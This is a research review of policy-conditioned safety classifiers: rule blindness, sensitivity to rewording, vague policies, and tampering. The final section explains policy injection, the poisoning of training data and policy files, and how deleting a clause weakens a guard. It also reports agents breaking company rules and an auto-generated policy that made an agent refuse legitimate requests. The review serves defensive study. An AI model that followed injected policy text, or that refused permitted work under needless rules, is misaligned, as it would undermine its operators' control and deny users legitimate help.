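| Llama 3.1 8B, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Best detector trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

LPG-4B fell from 0.943 on OmniCompliance to 0.535 here, little better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model used as a judge, did no better when it had to answer in a single token. It got about three quarters of the sets entirely right when it was given the same rules and scenarios but could reason first. The cases are therefore solvable, even by a model far from the strongest available in 2026.

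However, the researchers ran the reasoning test on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt and one random seed. The published percentage matches 29 correct sets out of 39, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 85%. Reasoning also used more computation than a one-token verdict, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of more computation.

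The paper's claim that rule blindness affects every guard model it tested is also narrower than it sounds, because LPG-4B was the only guard model in the crossed test that received the written rule as its policy. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never received the rule, so their results follow from their design, f(x), and provide no evidence about policy-conditioned classifiers. The paper did not test gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE, and its crossed results do not include DynaGuard.

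The crossed cases also all depend on comparing a number with one of two thresholds, which a content moderator seldom has to do. A model can fail these cases because it mixes up the two thresholds. A classifier might apply a revised definition of harassment correctly and still fail on the bank accounts, or the other way round.

Evidence on general models is mixed. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), a later study of compliance with regulations such as the European data protection law, found that four general models judged 90% to 92% of cases correctly but had low scores for sensitivity to the rule. It concludes that they reach correct verdicts without relying on the rule. By contrast, Weng and colleagues found that large general judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a policy went from strict to lenient, almost always from unsafe to safe. This difference may be partly because models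 notice a whole policy becoming more lenient more easily than two swapped numbers.

### Naming the right rule without applying it

When LPG-4B flags an item, it must also give the number of the violated rule. According to *LPG*, this ties each verdict to a specific clause and makes the verdict auditable. Sadhu and colleagues tested this claim with 200 violations from the crossed set. They put each violated rule in a list with four rules from other areas, and LPG-4B flagged 182 of the 200. They then edited the lists.

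| Change to the list | Flagged cases that turned safe | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Violated rule removed | 44.5% | 100% |
| All rules removed | 44.5% | 100% |
| Violated rule swapped for its permissive counterpart | 7.1% | 100% |
| More irrelevant rules added | 2.7% | 0% |

LPG-4B named the right rule 91% to 95% of the time. But replacing that rule with one that permitted the same conduct changed the verdict in only about 13 of the 182 cases, or 7%. Shuffling the list of rules changed a similar share of verdicts, 7.5%.

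The high score for naming rules is weak evidence of understanding, because the other four rules came from different areas. For a case about a dormant bank account, a model can pick the only rule about bank accounts without understanding it. The permissive counterpart contains the same terms with the limits swapped, so a model that matches topics will match it to the case just as well. Topic matching would also explain why removing the rule had a much larger effect than reversing it. LPG-4B's verdict depends somewhat on the policy text, but apparently more on whether a rule covers the subject than on what the rule allows. With no rules at all, it still flagged more than half of the cases.

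LPG-4B's training may have contributed to this. The policy list for an unsafe training example always included the violated rules, so the model, like GSPR, could learn to reach its verdict from the content alone and use the list only to find the violated rule's number.

The developers' results don't contradict the audit. They tested LPG-4B on a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and some violated rules removed. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B, the model whose weakness on these changes motivated the new design. The margin of error for their results is up to 1.3 points, so the 0.4-point difference isn't evidence that naming clauses made the verdicts more dependent on the rules. LPG-4B's large lead in their overall average comes from GuardSet-X, where it scored 96.9%, but its training data included other examples from that dataset.

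A company that sends customers the number of the rule they broke should therefore not assume that the rule caused the verdict. The classifier may only have cited the rule closest in topic to content it would have flagged anyway.

### Word counts on DynaBench

Sadhu and colleagues also tested how well word counts could predict the labels in seven compliance datasets. On DynaBench, a model that used word counts from the conversation, without access to the policy, reached an AUROC of 0.982. This figure comes from cross-validation, in which the model is trained on some of the test conversations and predicts the labels of the others.

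Sadhu and colleagues argue that a label fixed before the text is written, as in DynaBench, tends to leave traces in the text's vocabulary. Human experts labeled the documents about AI regulation in AIReg-Bench, yet word counts still reached 0.957. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer meets precise requirements, word counts reached only 0.574.

A high score on DynaBench therefore doesn't prove that a classifier read the policy. But the 0.982 doesn't mean that DynaGuard used the same shortcut. The word counter did poorly on the test set when it was trained on DynaBench's separate training set. Its F1 was between 0.51 and 0.61, below the 0.66 that flagging every conversation would give. The telltale words evidently differ between the two sets, and DynaGuard learned only from the training set.

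DynaBench scores can still show which classifiers are useless for custom rules. For example, Qwen3Guard missed almost every violation, which is informative no matter how predictable the labels are. DynaGuard's higher accuracy also means that it learned something that transfers to new rules. It may have learned to apply them, or to recognize how a chatbot sounds when it breaks a business rule. The removal test suggests that DynaGuard relies on more than the rules, because it often still flagged a conversation after the violated rules were removed.

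On DynaBench, LPG-4B reached an AUROC of 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case, and 0.913 with no policy. Sadhu and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to their setup rather than to extreme rule blindness. They limited LPG-4B's input to 1,024 tokens, so a long policy pushed out much of the conversation. The 0.913 mainly confirms that a model can predict these labels from the conversation alone.

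### Exceptions and invented terms

Another objection to DynaBench, made by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) in *SafePyramid*, is that rules such as "Never use emojis" test whether a model can follow instructions more than whether it can enforce a safety policy. Their own benchmark, built mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, has 1,000 conversations on subjects such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the classifier has to list every violated rule.

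The rules in the easiest policies are independent of each other. The next policies add exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. In one conversation, the chatbot tells a user how to use a named person's public posts and breaks a basic rule by not warning that this is not legal advice. The harder policy waives that rule for users under deadline pressure but requires the chatbot to tell them to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The chatbot doesn't do this, so under the harder policy it violates the exception's requirement instead of the basic rule. The hardest policies express similar rules in invented terms that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

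The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules. In the one-rule version, the model judges each rule separately, and the researchers give it the parts of the policy relevant to that rule.

| Model | Input | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
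| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Requiring an exact list is a strict standard because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, and the policies average 16 rules at the easiest level, 29 at the next and 33 at the hardest. The published disagreement rates imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of individual rules at each of the first two levels and between 6% and 9% at the hardest. Its drop from 54% to 35% between the first two levels therefore comes mainly from having more rules to judge, whereas the invented terms at the hardest level made it less accurate on each rule.

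For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the error rate per rule rose from 6–8% with independent rules to 11–24% with exceptions and conditions. On the policies with exceptions and conditions, its share of exact answers rose from 2% to 42% when it judged one rule at a time. The model can evidently apply a rule with its exceptions once someone has collected them, but it has trouble finding and combining them in a full policy. An operator could get some of this benefit by splitting a policy into separate checks, each with its own exceptions, but this would require many more calls to the model.

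In the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues examined, models often reacted to a phrase without checking how the conversation used it. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed that the condition was not met. In both cases the model had found the relevant rule, as LPG-4B usually did with the bank accounts, but misapplied it.

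SafePyramid also has a shortcut. Sadhu and colleagues found that word counts from a rule's text alone predicted whether the rule was violated with an AUROC above 0.90. A model trained on such data could therefore score well without using the conversation. The shortcut cannot explain the low scores in the table.

### Checking the reasoning against the verdict

Having every classifier reason is one possible repair, but reasoning helped less in other tests than the large amount it helped in the crossed test. On Song and colleagues' image pairs, where the correct verdict changes with the policy, reasoning raised the general model Qwen3.5-4B's share of correct pairs from 4.4% to 17.8%, and a larger version's from 18.6% to 29.8%. On SafePyramid, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference when the rules were independent. It added 5.5 points when the rules had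 exceptions and 14.5 when they used invented terms, on a score that gives credit for nearly correct lists.

Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow from it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe guard models that identify a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", or find nothing wrong and answer "unsafe". The researchers, most of them at Alibaba and Chinese universities, score each answer for two kinds of consistency:

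S = λ g(P, x, z) + (1 − λ) e(z, y).

As before, P is the policy, x the item, z the reasoning and y the verdict. A language model rates how correctly the reasoning applies the policy to the item (g) and how well the verdict follows from the reasoning (e). The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two ratings.

To make training data, Wang and colleagues gave a larger model the policy, an item and the correct verdict, and had it write reasoning to connect them. They trained their model, ConsisGuard, on only the high-scoring examples. In a second stage, they identified the parts of the network most involved in producing the reasoning and the verdict. They measured the relation between these parts in consistent examples and trained the model to preserve it.

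Both kinds of contradiction became rarer, but accuracy improved only slightly. The 7-billion-parameter ConsisGuard had an average F1 of 81.6% on users' messages and 81.7% on chatbots' replies, compared with 80.8% and 81.2% for GuardReasoner-8B. Without the second stage, ConsisGuard scored 81.1% and 80.8%. Replacing the second stage with a standard method that trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones produced higher consistency scores but a lower F1.

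Wang and colleagues used one fixed policy and tested on ordinary harms, so their results don't show whether a model is rule-blind. A model could reason from its usual idea of harm, reach a verdict consistent with that reasoning, and score well because the policy happens to agree. The term g could expose such a model if the policy changed. In the bank example, reasoning that cites a $1,000 retail limit misstates the second rule. But the language model that supplies the rating would have to detect the error, and to do so it would have to read the rule as carefully as the classifier should have.

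### Training on changed rules

Training on edited policies addresses the problem more directly, and some results are better than LPG-4B's. The model in *SingGuard* cleared most items that only the default policy bans. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which answers without reasoning, got most image pairs right, while the general model it started from got very few. A classifier that answers without reasoning can therefore learn to change its verdict with the policy, though the crossed test alone might cast doubt on this.

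Neither test rules out every shortcut. A classifier could get many of Song and colleagues' pairs right by judging how strict each policy sounds, a flaw that led Sadhu and colleagues to abandon their first design. Ruling this out would require adding to each pair a second image for which the two policies' verdicts are reversed. For example, one policy might allow nudity in medical pictures but ban it in paintings, while the other did the reverse. Neither policy would then be stricter, so the classifier would have to find the exception that applies to the picture.

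## How wording, length and ambiguity in the policy affect the verdict

A classifier that follows its policy should change its verdict when a rule changes and keep it when somebody only rewords the rule. Weng and colleagues include both requirements in what they call policy invariance. The second matters to any operator who tidies up a policy or moves its exceptions into a separate section, because such edits should not change what users may do.

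### Rewording without changing the meaning

Weng and colleagues gave language models a record of an AI agent's actions and a six-rule policy covering topics such as fraud and the sharing of user data, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. They then asked again with reworded versions of the policy. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Others used synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". A third kind put the exceptions first, so that a ban on sharing private information without authorisation began by stating when sharing is acceptable.

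Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: how strong the obligation is, what conduct it covers, which exceptions apply, who has to justify the conduct, what the verdict is in case of doubt, and how serious a breach has to be. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers replaced the rest until every rewrite passed.

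A model can also change its verdict when nothing in its input has changed. The researchers therefore ran the original prompt three times and measured how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which verdicts flipped after a rewrite:

excess flip rate = P(flip after rewording) − P(disagreement between identical runs).

The correction makes a large difference for GPT-5.4-mini. Each kind of equivalent rewrite flipped 6% to 10% of its verdicts, but its verdicts also differed between identical runs 6.8% of the time. The table gives this run-to-run variation and the excess flip rates, in percent.

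| Model | Identical runs disagree | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. An excess of 9.1% means that an edit most policy writers would consider cosmetic changed about 91 additional verdicts per 1,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no excess.

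A rewrite that the annotators approved may still change the policy's meaning. In the published example of a synonym rewrite, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent". A manager can authorise the release of an employee's file without the employee's consent, so a model that changed its verdict after this rewrite could be right. This objection is weaker for the rewrite that puts the exceptions first, which had the largest effect, because the published example keeps the original terms almost unchanged.

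An operator cannot choose a stable model from this table alone. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini's average excess rose from 1.1%, the smallest among the four cheaper models, to 6.1%, the largest, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. The models also tended to flip on different items. A wording that works well with one model may therefore fail with its replacement.

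Irrelevant additions to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of the four cheaper models' verdicts. These figures include ordinary variation between identical runs, which could explain all of DeepSeek's 5.0% and about two thirds of GPT-5.4-mini's 10.5%. The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect, since 35 verdicts went from safe to unsafe and only 8 went the other way. Weng and colleagues suggest that official-looking details make a policy seem stricter.

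### Unreasonable flips

Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate GPT-5.6 Sol as "fragile", because they classify 31% of its flips as unreasonable. They call a flip unreasonable if it follows an equivalent rewrite and the case is clear, meaning that human labellers gave it the same label under both a strict and a lenient standard.

The 31% is the share of all observed flips that count as unreasonable, meaning they occurred in clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. The researchers do not correct it for ordinary variation. About 100 of the 150 cases were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, while the other two deliberately shifted the emphasis. If flips fell at random, about 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%, would count as unreasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol's share is lower, so it is not evidence that rewording affects this model. The "fragile" rating depends entirely on this figure, because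 the model loses no points on the other two parts of the score. Its verdicts do vary between identical runs, which is a separate problem for an operator.

On clear cases, equivalent rewrites of the policy flipped 2.7% to 6.5% of the cheaper models' verdicts beyond ordinary variation. These figures exclude Gemini answers that the researchers' software could not read. The kind of model that an operator would probably choose for large volumes of traffic is therefore sensitive to wording.

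### Noticing strictness but missing a clause

The same study also tested a change that should alter verdicts. Its strict policy used absolute terms and told the model to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy covered the same six subjects in qualified terms, such as "clearly and significantly", and told the model to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. As noted earlier, switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. All but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe.

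These large changes don't necessarily contradict the evidence of rule blindness. The lenient policy differs from the strict one throughout, including in its instruction for doubtful cases, so a model can respond to it without applying any particular clause. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" had much less effect, with excess flip rates between −2.5% and 6.1%.

The results on clear cases also suggest that the models respond to how strict a policy is overall. Switching between the study's two policies flipped 30% to 68% of the four cheaper models' verdicts on these cases, although human labellers had given them the same label under both of their own standards. The labellers' standards differed from the study's policies, so the comparison is rough. Still, many of these flips may have been in the expected direction but produced the wrong verdict. A model that simply became more permissive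 would do well on this test but fail the crossed cases about bank accounts, where neither rule is more lenient overall.

*Verdict Without the Rule* suggests that the evidence is also mixed because the supplied rule does not determine the outcome in many test cases. In cases where it did, the score for sensitivity to a swapped rule rose to between 0.73 and 1.00. The study's one guard model was the least sensitive and least accurate of the five models, although the researchers had to adapt it to accept custom rules.

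An operator can therefore expect a general model's verdicts to change when the whole policy becomes stricter or more lenient. A small guard model that answers in a single step may miss the change when the policy reverses an exception, and the operator can only find out by testing that exception.

### More rules and more exceptions

Mistakes accumulate as a policy grows, even if each rule is as easy as the last. If a model judges each rule correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets all K rules right with probability

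q^K.

With q = 0.96, this is 52% for 16 rules and 31% for 29.

The second level of Zhang and colleagues' SafePyramid benchmark includes exceptions and conditions, and it raises the average number of rules from 16 to 29. A lower score there could therefore come from the number of rules or from how they interact. The third column below uses the formula to show the score each model would reach at the second level if only the number of rules mattered. All figures are percentages of cases with exactly the right list.

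| Model | Independent rules | Expected from the number of rules | Observed with exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 33 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 38 | 30.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 32 | 19.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 18 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 loses no more than the additional rules would explain. The other three models lose more, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the only guard model of the four, exceeds its expected loss by the most. The third column is only approximate because real errors are not independent. But Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 are almost level on independent rules and 16 points apart when the rules interact, so a test with simple rules is a poor guide to performance on a policy full of exceptions.

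Exceptions were also the largest source of errors at the second level for most models. Zhang and colleagues found that running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, which lets the model work through a task in steps, raised its exact score on these policies from 33.3% to 41.1% in a smaller sample. On policies with independent rules, this raised the score by only 0.3 points.

A longer policy can also be a better one. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) at Spotify tested how the presentation of a policy affects GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model. They used 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled by type of violation. When they rewrote the policy without meaning to change its content, a version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy and a wordy version the lowest. Adding new facts and examples raised average accuracy, though not equally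 for every type of violation. Together, these results suggest that policy writers should cut padding but keep information that helps to decide cases.

With two of the rewrites, one more concise and the other with different punctuation, the classifier had almost identical accuracy (78.97% and 78.90%) but gave different verdicts on some requests. Retrained fixed-policy classifiers also disagree on individual requests despite similar accuracy. When the policy is in the prompt, a change of punctuation may be enough to alter verdicts, although some of the differences could be ordinary variation between runs. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every edit to the prompt and the reason for it, so that an operator can trace a shift in verdicts to a particular edit.

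### Rules about facts the classifier cannot see

A classifier can't apply some rules, even clear ones, because they depend on facts missing from its input. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an AI agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and HR may see. Nothing in the agent's input, including the file's name, reveals this.

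The argument about the two sites applies here too. Suppose a second company has the same policy and the same folder, but its reference sheet is open to all staff. The item x and the policy P are identical in both companies, so f(x, P) returns the same verdict for both, and that verdict is wrong for one of them. The classifier needs a further input with the facts about the file and its recipient, which a better-written policy cannot supply.

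Wu and Gong of Atlassian tested five models as agents on 60 requests that would break a company rule and 60 harmless ones. Without the policy, the agents broke the rules in 286 of 300 risky trials (95.3%). With general rules in the prompt, but no information about which files or people were restricted, the number fell to 122 (40.7%). The effect varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still breaking the rules in 25% of risky trials and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

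Since the agents could not see the deciding facts, they must have relied on hints in the requests or become more cautious overall. The published figures do not show how much useful work any added caution prevented, because for harmless requests Wu and Gong counted violations, which went from 18 to 17 in 300 trials, but not needless refusals. Their prompt also told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably increased violations.

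The researchers then built a checker, Sentinel, with access to a database of employees, outside contacts and documents. It works out where information would go if the agent's action went ahead, and blocks the action if that would break a rule. Sentinel classified 93.0% of the agents' records correctly, compared with 68.8% for a program that searched the visible text for suspicious words and numbers. However, the researchers designed the database to contain every relevant fact. In a separate simulation, removing a random half of its entries reduced the share of violations that Sentinel caught from 100% to about 52%.

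A classifier can report that facts are missing instead of guessing. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a language model that checked each of 11 loan applications against 36 rules. It could answer "missing information", and did so mainly when a rule referred to a document it had not received. It also found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the lenders already knew about, though it wrongly flagged some other rules. An operator can respond to "missing information" by attaching the document, but would not know to do so if the model had wrongly answered "compliant".

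### When the policy itself is unclear

Even when a classifier has all the facts, a rule may have several reasonable readings. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare written rules for AI systems with laws. They note that a model told to "minimize harm" may count only physical harm in one case and include damage to a reputation in the next. In their main example, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots from letting humans come to harm. When told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their safety.

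Rules can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tests model specifications, the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. Twelve models responded to more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values. Where the models disagreed strongly, answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios. The study traces such disagreement to contradictions between principles, ambiguous wording and a lack of detail.

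The operator of a classifier can use the same method. Several models judge a sample of items under the draft policy, and a person reads the items on which they disagree. Some disagreements will come from differences between the models, not from the policy's wording. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that models resolve an ambiguous specification by prioritizing different values. Agreement doesn't prove that a policy is clear, because models can share a misreading. The agreement threshold for CoPE's training policies has the same weakness.

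Legal systems limit ambiguity in several ways. Legislatures and agencies amend unclear rules, higher-ranking laws override lower ones, courts follow earlier rulings, and judges use methods of interpretation such as keeping to the plain wording or considering the law's purpose. A study by He and colleagues tested two of these ideas on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat. One procedure revised rules until judgments varied less across a panel of models, and the other told the models which method of interpretation to use. Both made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, however, and a revised rule may be clear because it has lost part of its meaning. The policy's owner still has to check that the new text expresses what they want.

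### Making a vague rule testable

The six points that Weng and colleagues' annotators checked are also a useful list for a policy writer. Suppose the gaming forum has the rule "Don't make other members feel unwelcome." It states a firm obligation but leaves the other five points open: whether remarks about groups count, whether members may quote an insult to report it, who has to show that a remark was a joke, what to do in case of doubt, and how unpleasant a post has to be to break the rule.

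The staff might replace it with this text:

> A post violates this rule if it insults another member as a person, or tells a member to leave the forum or stop playing. Members may criticise how somebody played, and they may quote an insult to report it. A joking tone makes no difference. If the post does not show whether its target is a member, answer "needs review".

Five posts show what the new text settles and what it costs.

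| Post | Vague rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Your aim was awful last night." | Unclear | Permitted |
| "You're pathetic. Quit the game." | Violation | Violation |
| "Sam told me, 'You're pathetic. Quit the game.' Please deal with him." | Unclear | Permitted |
| "You're pathetic, haha. Same time tomorrow?" | Unclear | Violation |
| "Women ruin every match." | Violation | Permitted |

The staff can now test individual clauses. If they replace the exception for reports with a ban on quoting insults, the verdict on the third post should become "violation". If they only move the exception to the beginning, no verdict should change. They should run each version several times so they don't mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the edit.

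In the last two rows, the rewritten rule serves its purpose worse than the vague one. It forbids a joke between friends and allows a remark that would make many members feel unwelcome. The staff can address the remark by banning insults against groups, but the joke is harder to deal with because the post does not show whether the two players are friends. Each repair also makes the policy longer, often by adding an exception, and exceptions were the hardest part of SafePyramid for most models.

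Platforms traded discretion for consistency long before they used language models. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that large platforms do not let most of their frontline reviewers use discretion, because hundreds of people have to reach the same decision. Their policies are therefore detailed codes that leave little to personal judgment, often with instructions on when to pass a case to somebody with more time. A classifier can apply the same kind of code, and allowing an answer such as "needs review" leaves some room for judgment.

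Palla and colleagues worry that language models will push platforms further in this direction. Policy experts may come to prefer rules that a model handles well over rules that suit the community, and platforms may end up with similar, simplified policies. When people labelled the training data, their questions and disagreements showed policy writers where a rule did not fit real cases. A platform that puts its policy in a prompt loses this feedback unless it has people review verdicts. Palla and colleagues do not measure how often platforms have simplified policies to suit models, so this is a plausible risk and not an established trend.

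Leaving some rules vague can also be useful, because a broad standard can cover conduct that nobody foresaw, such as a new way of driving members off the forum without insulting them. According to He and colleagues, the value of such standards depends on the institutions that correct misreadings. A forum where members can appeal to a person can therefore use vaguer rules than one where the classifier's verdict is final.

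Converting a policy into separate rules can also omit parts of it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies for AI agents into rules that software checks before each action. The system extracted rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of an airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of a retail policy. The study measures compliance against the extracted rules and a handwritten set, so an agent could ignore any clause missing from both without lowering its score. Someone has to compare the rules with the original policy section by section to find such gaps.

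## Policy injection and who can write to the classifier's input

A well-written policy helps only if the classifier judges by that text and no other. In policy injection, text from someone without authority acts as policy. Whether this can succeed depends first on who can write each part of the input.

### Who writes what

Up to four parties may write parts of the classifier's input, although the notation f(x, P) treats the policy as one document by one author. For example, a provider might host the gaming forum's classifier, and the forum might let clubs add rules for their own pages.

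| Part of the input | Author | Example | What it should govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base instructions | The provider | "Answer only VIOLATION or SAFE" | Every customer's verdicts |
| Operator's policy | The forum's staff | Ban on cheating tips | All posts on the forum |
| Retrieved or customer-supplied policy text | A club, or an outside organisation | Ban on plot spoilers | Posts on that club's pages |
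| Item | Whoever wrote the post | "Run this script and the game will aim for you." | Nothing |

The classifier should use the item only as evidence for judging that item, and nothing in it should change the rules. The other three parts of the input have the authority to set rules, but for different sets of verdicts.

Real systems do not always keep these parts separate. A software library documented on mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the operator's policy in the system message, which a hosted service would normally reserve for the provider. OpenAI publishes policies on teenagers' safety as prompts that developers can adopt and adapt. When a developer pastes one into a policy, every sentence in it gains the developer's full authority, even those the developer did not read. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform where each request specifies which harm categories are active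 and how sensitive the detection is. Anyone who can alter the program that sends the requests can therefore loosen the policy without editing a policy file.

### Three different failures

A classifier can mistake text in the item it is judging for a policy rule or exception, which lets the item's author influence the verdict. The damage is usually limited to the items that contain such text. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), hostile instructions rarely succeeded in direct chat but did so more often when they arrived through tools or outside content.

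Someone without authority can also alter the policy itself. A former moderator whose account still works might delete the ban on cheating tips, or a club might edit policy text that the forum retrieves for all its pages. The classifier then works as designed but applies the wrong rules.

The last failure occurs when an authorised operator writes a harmful or careless policy. OpenAI states that with gpt-oss-safeguard "the developer always decides what policy to use". A forum owner could ban criticism of the owner, and a classifier that follows its policy would enforce the ban. Careless policies are probably more common than malicious ones. For example, a rule against "posts about weapons" would remove most discussion of a shooting game.

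A program can also write a careless rule. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied a system that writes new security rules for an AI agent after each attack it detects. After an attack that added an outsider to a private channel, the system sometimes wrote a rule against adding any members, and the agent then refused legitimate requests to add people. The system could also write such rules without an attacker, when it misclassified a colleague's ordinary request as harmful.

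These failures need different remedies. A signature on the policy file can reveal an unauthorised edit, but it does not protect against a deceptive post, and a careless rule written by an authorised operator will still have a valid signature.

### Corrupted training data and corrupted policy files

Deceptive items threaten both designs, and someone can corrupt the norms of either. For a fixed-policy classifier, this happens in the training data.

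| | Fixed-policy classifier | Policy-conditioned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where someone can corrupt its norms | Training examples and labels | Policy file or retrieved policy text |
| Ease of change | Needs access to the data and takes effect after the next training run | Needs write access to a text file and can take effect on the next item |
| Decisions affected | Those the bad examples influence, for every customer of the model | Those the altered rule governs, for every site that uses the file |
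| Detection | Hard, because no readable text contains the learned rule | Easy if someone compares the file with an approved copy |
| Repair | Find the bad data, retrain and test again | Restore the old file and judge the affected items again |

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites research in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate markedly weakened spam filters. A larger dataset does not necessarily reduce the risk. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of corrupted documents needed for an attack stayed about the same as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and their training sets grew with them. They saw the same pattern when they corrupted fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning is usually how developers turn a general model into a safety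 classifier.

The designs differ most in how they are repaired. An operator can repair a policy file by restoring an earlier version, but *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) states that nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a hidden malicious behaviour that a model learned in fine-tuning. *Patcher* (2026) attempts such a repair from a single reported error, without the original training data, but it requires access to the model's weights and a small set of clean examples.

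Policy-conditioned classifiers compare less favourably than the table suggests, because they are trained models too. Someone who corrupted their training data could teach them to misread a sound policy, so they can be attacked through both their training data and their policy input. Some fixed-policy classifiers also depend on a text file, such as Anthropic's constitution or the Qwen Team's labelling instructions. An unauthorised edit to either text would affect the finished classifier only after a training run, which gives the developer time to notice the edit and a natural point at which to test.

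### Does obedience make tampering worse?

A classifier that reliably follows the policy it is given will also follow that policy after someone has tampered with it. A classifier that ignores the policy text resists this tampering, but only because it ignores legitimate changes too.

A simple model shows when this trade is worth making. Suppose that in one month authorised edits should change the verdict on L items, and unauthorised edits would change it on T others. Let g be the share of these items on which the classifier follows the edited text. Since it has only the text to go by, assume that g is the same for both kinds of edit. The number of wrong verdicts is then

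(1 − g)L + gT = L − g(L − T).

A classifier makes a mistake when it ignores an authorised policy change or follows an unauthorised one. If authorised changes outnumber unauthorised ones, a classifier that follows changes more often makes fewer mistakes. The removal test in *LPG* gives rough rates for how often two models follow a change: 36% for DynaGuard-8B and 82% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. At those rates, with 1,000 authorised changes and 50 unauthorised ones, DynaGuard would make 658 mistakes and Qwen3-4B 221. With 2,000 unauthorised changes instead of 50, DynaGuard would make 1,360 mistakes and Qwen3-4B 1,820.

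The same percentage therefore measures quality if the operator deleted the rule and vulnerability if an intruder did. Operators presumably edit their own policies far more often than intruders do, which favours an obedient classifier. But the formula counts every mistake equally, and an intruder would delete the rule whose removal does the most harm. An operator who fears one missed threat more than a hundred wrongly deleted jokes should weight T to reflect that.

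Rule blindness, where a classifier responds little to what a rule permits, is also poor protection against tampering. Removing a single rule often didn't change DynaGuard's verdicts, but an intruder who deleted its whole policy would have disabled it almost completely. Irrelevant details in a policy can change some models' verdicts too.

An unauthorised editor could badly weaken a classifier by removing one short definition from its policy. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) tested a classifier of the same name, which stops programmers from sending passwords and confidential data to AI coding agents, by deleting parts of its policy in turn. Without the definition of prompt injection, the share of forbidden prompts it stopped fell by 46.8 percentage points. Only about 28% of the forbidden prompts in their dataset belonged to that category, so unless the test set had a very different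 mix, the deletion also weakened the detection of other violations.

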